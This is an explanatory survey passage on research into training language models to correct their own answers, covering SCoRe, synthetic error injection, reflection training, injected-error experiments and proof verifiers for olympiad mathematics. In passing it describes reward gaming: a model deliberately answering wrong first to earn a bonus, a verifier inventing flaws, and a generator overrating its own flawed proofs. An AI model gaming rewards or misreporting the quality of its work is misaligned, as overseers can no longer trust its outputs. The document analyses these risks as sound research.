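Few of the models described so far were trained to correct their own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to do this. Before the training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy on MATH500 by 11.2 points, but afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Teaching a model to correct its wrong answers has proved harder, and success seems to depend on which errors the model practises on.

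### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. They had Gemini answer competition problems and revise its answers, then built two sets of examples. One set contained only revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

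The table shows correction and corruption rates calculated from their results on 500 problems. The last row is for SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed instead.

| Training | Right at first | Right after review | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions and right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
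| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired answers and right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In the set of successful revisions, every first answer is wrong, so the set has no examples where the model should keep its answer. After training, the model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers mostly fixed this but also halved the correction rate. When the same kind of examples were added to the paired answers, the review did not change any score. The researchers call this "behaviour collapse", meaning that the model learns to write a good first answer and then change it little or not at all.

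The other problem was that training changes the errors a model makes. As training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers by the original Gemini but worse at correcting its own new answers. With code, fine-tuning on paired answers likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score at repairing PaLM 2's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

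### Rewarding an improved answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and a program rewards the right ones, so the model always practises on its current errors. Behaviour collapse can still occur, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not grow.

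SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total rewards are:

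| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

The scheme now penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it also rewards a wrong answer followed by a right one more than two right answers. A model could in principle learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened on MATH500, where 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

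Before SCoRe training, Gemini corrected 23 of 237 wrong answers and changed 79 of 263 right ones to wrong. After it, Gemini corrected 29 of 200 wrong answers and changed 7 of 300 right ones to wrong. The drop in right answers changed to wrong is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in the correction rate is not statistically significant.

A better instruction might have prevented much of the original loss without any training. The review prompt included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above", which encourages changes much as "find problems" did in the 2023 experiment. With Self-Refine, a different review procedure, the untrained model lost only 1.0 point.

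The results on code are better evidence that a model can learn to repair errors. On HumanEval, SCoRe raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's correction rate from 17% to 32% and lowered its corruption rate from 9% to 6%. After training, a review raised accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before.

Reviewing answers with SCoRe before voting also raised accuracy more than voting alone. On MATH500, a majority vote over 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, reviewing each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

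The contribution of each part of the method is less clear. Without the first stage, a review added 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it added 2.6, but these differences amount to about ten problems out of 500. When the researchers trained the model only on single answers, its first answers were slightly better (61.8%), but a review then lowered its score by 2.4 points, so learning to solve problems did not by itself teach the model to review its solutions.

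Imitation can still serve as a starting point. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune a model on examples of checking and correcting, then train it further with reinforcement learning.

### Practising on artificial errors

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried a method that needs less and has worked for self-driving cars. They put artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to correct them.

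The main task was multiplying two four-digit numbers. To compute 1,234 × 5,678, a model multiplies 1,234 by each digit of 5,678 and adds up the results. One step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The researchers replaced this sum with 106,252, a carrying error, and followed it with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. They trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error. One in five training solutions contained one to four such errors.

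The artificial errors, which the researchers based on mistakes that models made on this task, closely resembled natural ones. To check this, they took 100 natural errors per model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each step where one occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared digit for digit among the artificial ones.

They then gave each model a solution that stopped just after its first error and let the model continue. The natural errors came from a twin of the model, trained the same way but without the artificial errors.

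| Model and task | Artificial errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, small Sudoku puzzles | 94% | 8% |

The Qwen model corrected 99% of the artificial multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. The training raised accuracy on whole multiplication problems by less than five points for all three models tested.

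The models likely failed on errors they had been trained on for the reason given earlier for injected errors in general. An artificial error usually falls on a step that the model can calculate correctly, and a natural one on a step that it may well get wrong again, even when the two look the same.

Suppose a model always gets 95 out of 100 steps right and always makes the same mistakes on the other five. By recalculating each step, it would catch 95% of errors inserted at random but none of its own. Wu and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism, but the repeated mistakes fit this explanation.

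The experiment tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also did not include reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so it can't show that reinforcement learning would have worked better. On the Sudoku puzzles, the training did raise accuracy by about ten points for two of the three models. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Tsui's fine-tuned Llama model, whose improvement he measured on errors the model had not made itself.

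### Teaching a reasoning model to reflect

Reasoning models already check their work in writing, but many of these checks achieve nothing. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason like R1, criticise its own answers to mathematical problems. They then fine-tuned the model on the critiques that led to the right answer.

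They followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded both right answers and good reflection. Another language model, such as GPT-4o, scored the reflection from 0 to 10. A reflection that called a right step wrong, or a wrong step right, could score at most 2.

To test the model as an evaluator, the researchers had it revise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of those answers were right. The last column gives the evaluator's average score when it solved the same problems by itself.

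| Evaluator | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision | Solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| After fine-tuning on its critiques | 4 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 50.0% | 63.1% |

The increase from one correction to nine is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between one and two correct answers made wrong is too small to be meaningful. The test does not measure self-correction because another model wrote the first answers.

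The last column is a fresh-solution control, the evaluator's score when it solves the problems alone. The evaluator scored lower than this control at every stage, so it would have done better by ignoring the first answers. But the gap shrank from 36 points to 13, because the score after revision rose by 30 points while the score for solving alone rose by only 7.5. The training mainly taught the model to use its existing problem-solving ability when checking someone else's work.

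Fine-tuning on critiques helped the smallest model least. Averaged over four test sets, it raised problem-solving scores by 0.5 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.2 points for the model with 7 billion and 1.7 points for the model with 14 billion.

### Does written checking repair anything?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", as the word counts in an earlier section showed. Wang and colleagues counted such phrases in right and wrong answers. Before they trained it, the 7B model got 55.6% of its AIME 2024 answers right, but those answers contained only 26% of the phrases. A wrong answer therefore had about 3.6 times as many as a right one, on average. A lot of checking is clearly no sign of a right answer, but this doesn't show that checking is harmful, because the model may check more when a problem is hard.

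Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested whether later reasoning corrects a bad first step. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, since the word often marks a change of approach. They made the model answer immediately after this step and compared that answer with the one it gave after its full reasoning.

With the same 7B model on AIME problems, final accuracy was 40 points lower on average when the early answer was wrong. Early answers are wrong more often on harder problems, which could explain part of the difference. But among problems of similar difficulty, the difference was still 33 points for the easiest group and 43 for the hardest. The model also wrote about as much after a right early answer as after a wrong one.

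The researchers then placed a single wrong number in an otherwise correct solution. In one example, the solution reaches the fraction 100/13, and the next step is to add 100 and 13. They changed the sum from 113 to 103, used the altered solution as the start of the model's reasoning, and added "Alternatively" to prompt the model to continue.

| Model | Right answer after the correct solution | Right answer after the altered solution |
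|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The correct solution reveals the answer, so the middle column does not measure how well the models solve the problems alone. But the last column is surprising, because one easy addition would have exposed the mistake in the example.

Larger reasoning models can do much better. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models begin a solution, inserted an error into the first 100 tokens and let the models finish. They also gave every model the same set of altered openings from another model to continue. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that six of the seven models solved.

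| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ-32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Among the non-reasoning models, the two largest recovered far more often than the smaller ones. Training also mattered, since QwQ recovered from errors in its own openings more often than a Qwen model more than twice its size. It lost this advantage when it continued another model's text. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether QwQ checks for errors depends on the style of the text before it. The models come from different families, so the table can't separate the effects of size and training.

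These errors were all artificial. To test natural errors, Liao and colleagues collected 53 difficult problems with wrong first steps by the 7B reasoning model. They kept only starts from which neither that model nor the 14B model in the same family had recovered. Seven of the eight reasoning models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower (about two to six problems) with the wrong start than without it. Qwen3-235B, the best of the eight, scored 47.2% either way. The losses are small partly because the models often failed on these problems even without the wrong start.

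### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A reasoning model first writes its reasoning and then a separate final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the final answer can be right even when the reasoning ends with a wrong answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the false claim that 3 + 4 = 6. The model then calculated that ten eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. But in its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right amount, $18, without mentioning the error.

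The researchers call it hidden self-correction when a model corrects an error only in its final answer. Three of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems with an injected error, and corrected the error in their written reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its written reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in its final answer in 20.1%.

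The R1 models corrected almost none of these errors during their written checking and made their corrections afterwards, when they wrote their final answers.

The same models rarely corrected their own wrong reasoning. The paper gives these cases as shares of all questions, and the last column converts them to shares of the questions on which the reasoning was wrong.

| Model | Injected error, right only in the final answer | Own wrong reasoning, right final answer |
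|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 5% |

The last column is based on few cases, but the difference for the R1 models is far too large to be due to chance. This difference fits the explanation for the multiplication results, since a model that can add 3 and 4 will get 7 when it writes the sum again.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally rather than solving the problem again. To test this, they hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, and the R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. But a model could have redone the sum, because its reasoning repeats the numbers from the question. Memory of the published answers is a less likely explanation, because the R1 models recovered in 69% to 72% of cases on new questions with different names and numbers.

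The researchers also measured how the models' internal activity differed between runs with and without a hidden correction. They then added this difference to the activity during new runs. On GSM8K problems with injected errors, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to almost 90%. On ordinary AIME problems, where any errors are the model's own, none of the four models solved more than two extra problems in either year's set of 30.

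### Solving, checking and revising proofs

Olympiad problems usually ask for a proof, so a program can't grade the work by checking a final number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to check proofs. At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to rate them as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal error. Its reward depends on how close this score is to an expert's. A verifier could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the researchers also trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported problems exist. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the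 verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

The generator then learned to write a proof and an assessment of it. The proof counts for 76% of its reward and the assessment for 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof but correctly reports the flaws can earn 24% of the full reward, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is complete. This gives the model an incentive to look for errors while it can still fix them.

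For the hardest problems, the finished model acts as both generator and verifier:

1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found problems.
3. It writes a revised proof for each pair, 512 in all, and adds them to the pool.
4. It repeats the selection and revision for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

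One problem can therefore take more than 8,000 proofs. Expert graders found that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, it produced a proof that passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified real flaws in the proofs that fell short. Training can evidently make a model a useful judge of its own work, though these contests contain few problems.

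Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks makes up for a verifier that often misses errors. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 will miss it about 0.1% of the time. The verifier must also raise very few false alarms, because a 1% chance of a false alarm per check would block almost half of the correct proofs. Both figures assume that the checks make errors independently, but repeated attempts by one model tend to share errors.

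*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system that uses instructions instead of special training. Its verifier writes bug reports that separate critical errors from gaps in the justification, and an optional step removes reports of problems that don't exist. The paper reports, from long use of the verifier, that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags steps that mathematicians would find obvious.

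A formal proof checker, such as Lean, removes most of the uncertainty about whether the checker will accept a flawed proof. It is an ordinary program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so the proof has to be in a formal language that the program can read. Formal checking matters most when a system makes many attempts. A language model that accepts one flawed proof in a thousand will accept about eight out of 8,000, and the system may stop at one of them, whereas a formal checker would reject all 8,000.

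The checker can also show the model which step failed, as the programs that checked GPT-4's puzzle solutions did. It does not find the proof, and it can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A person or another model has to check that translation.
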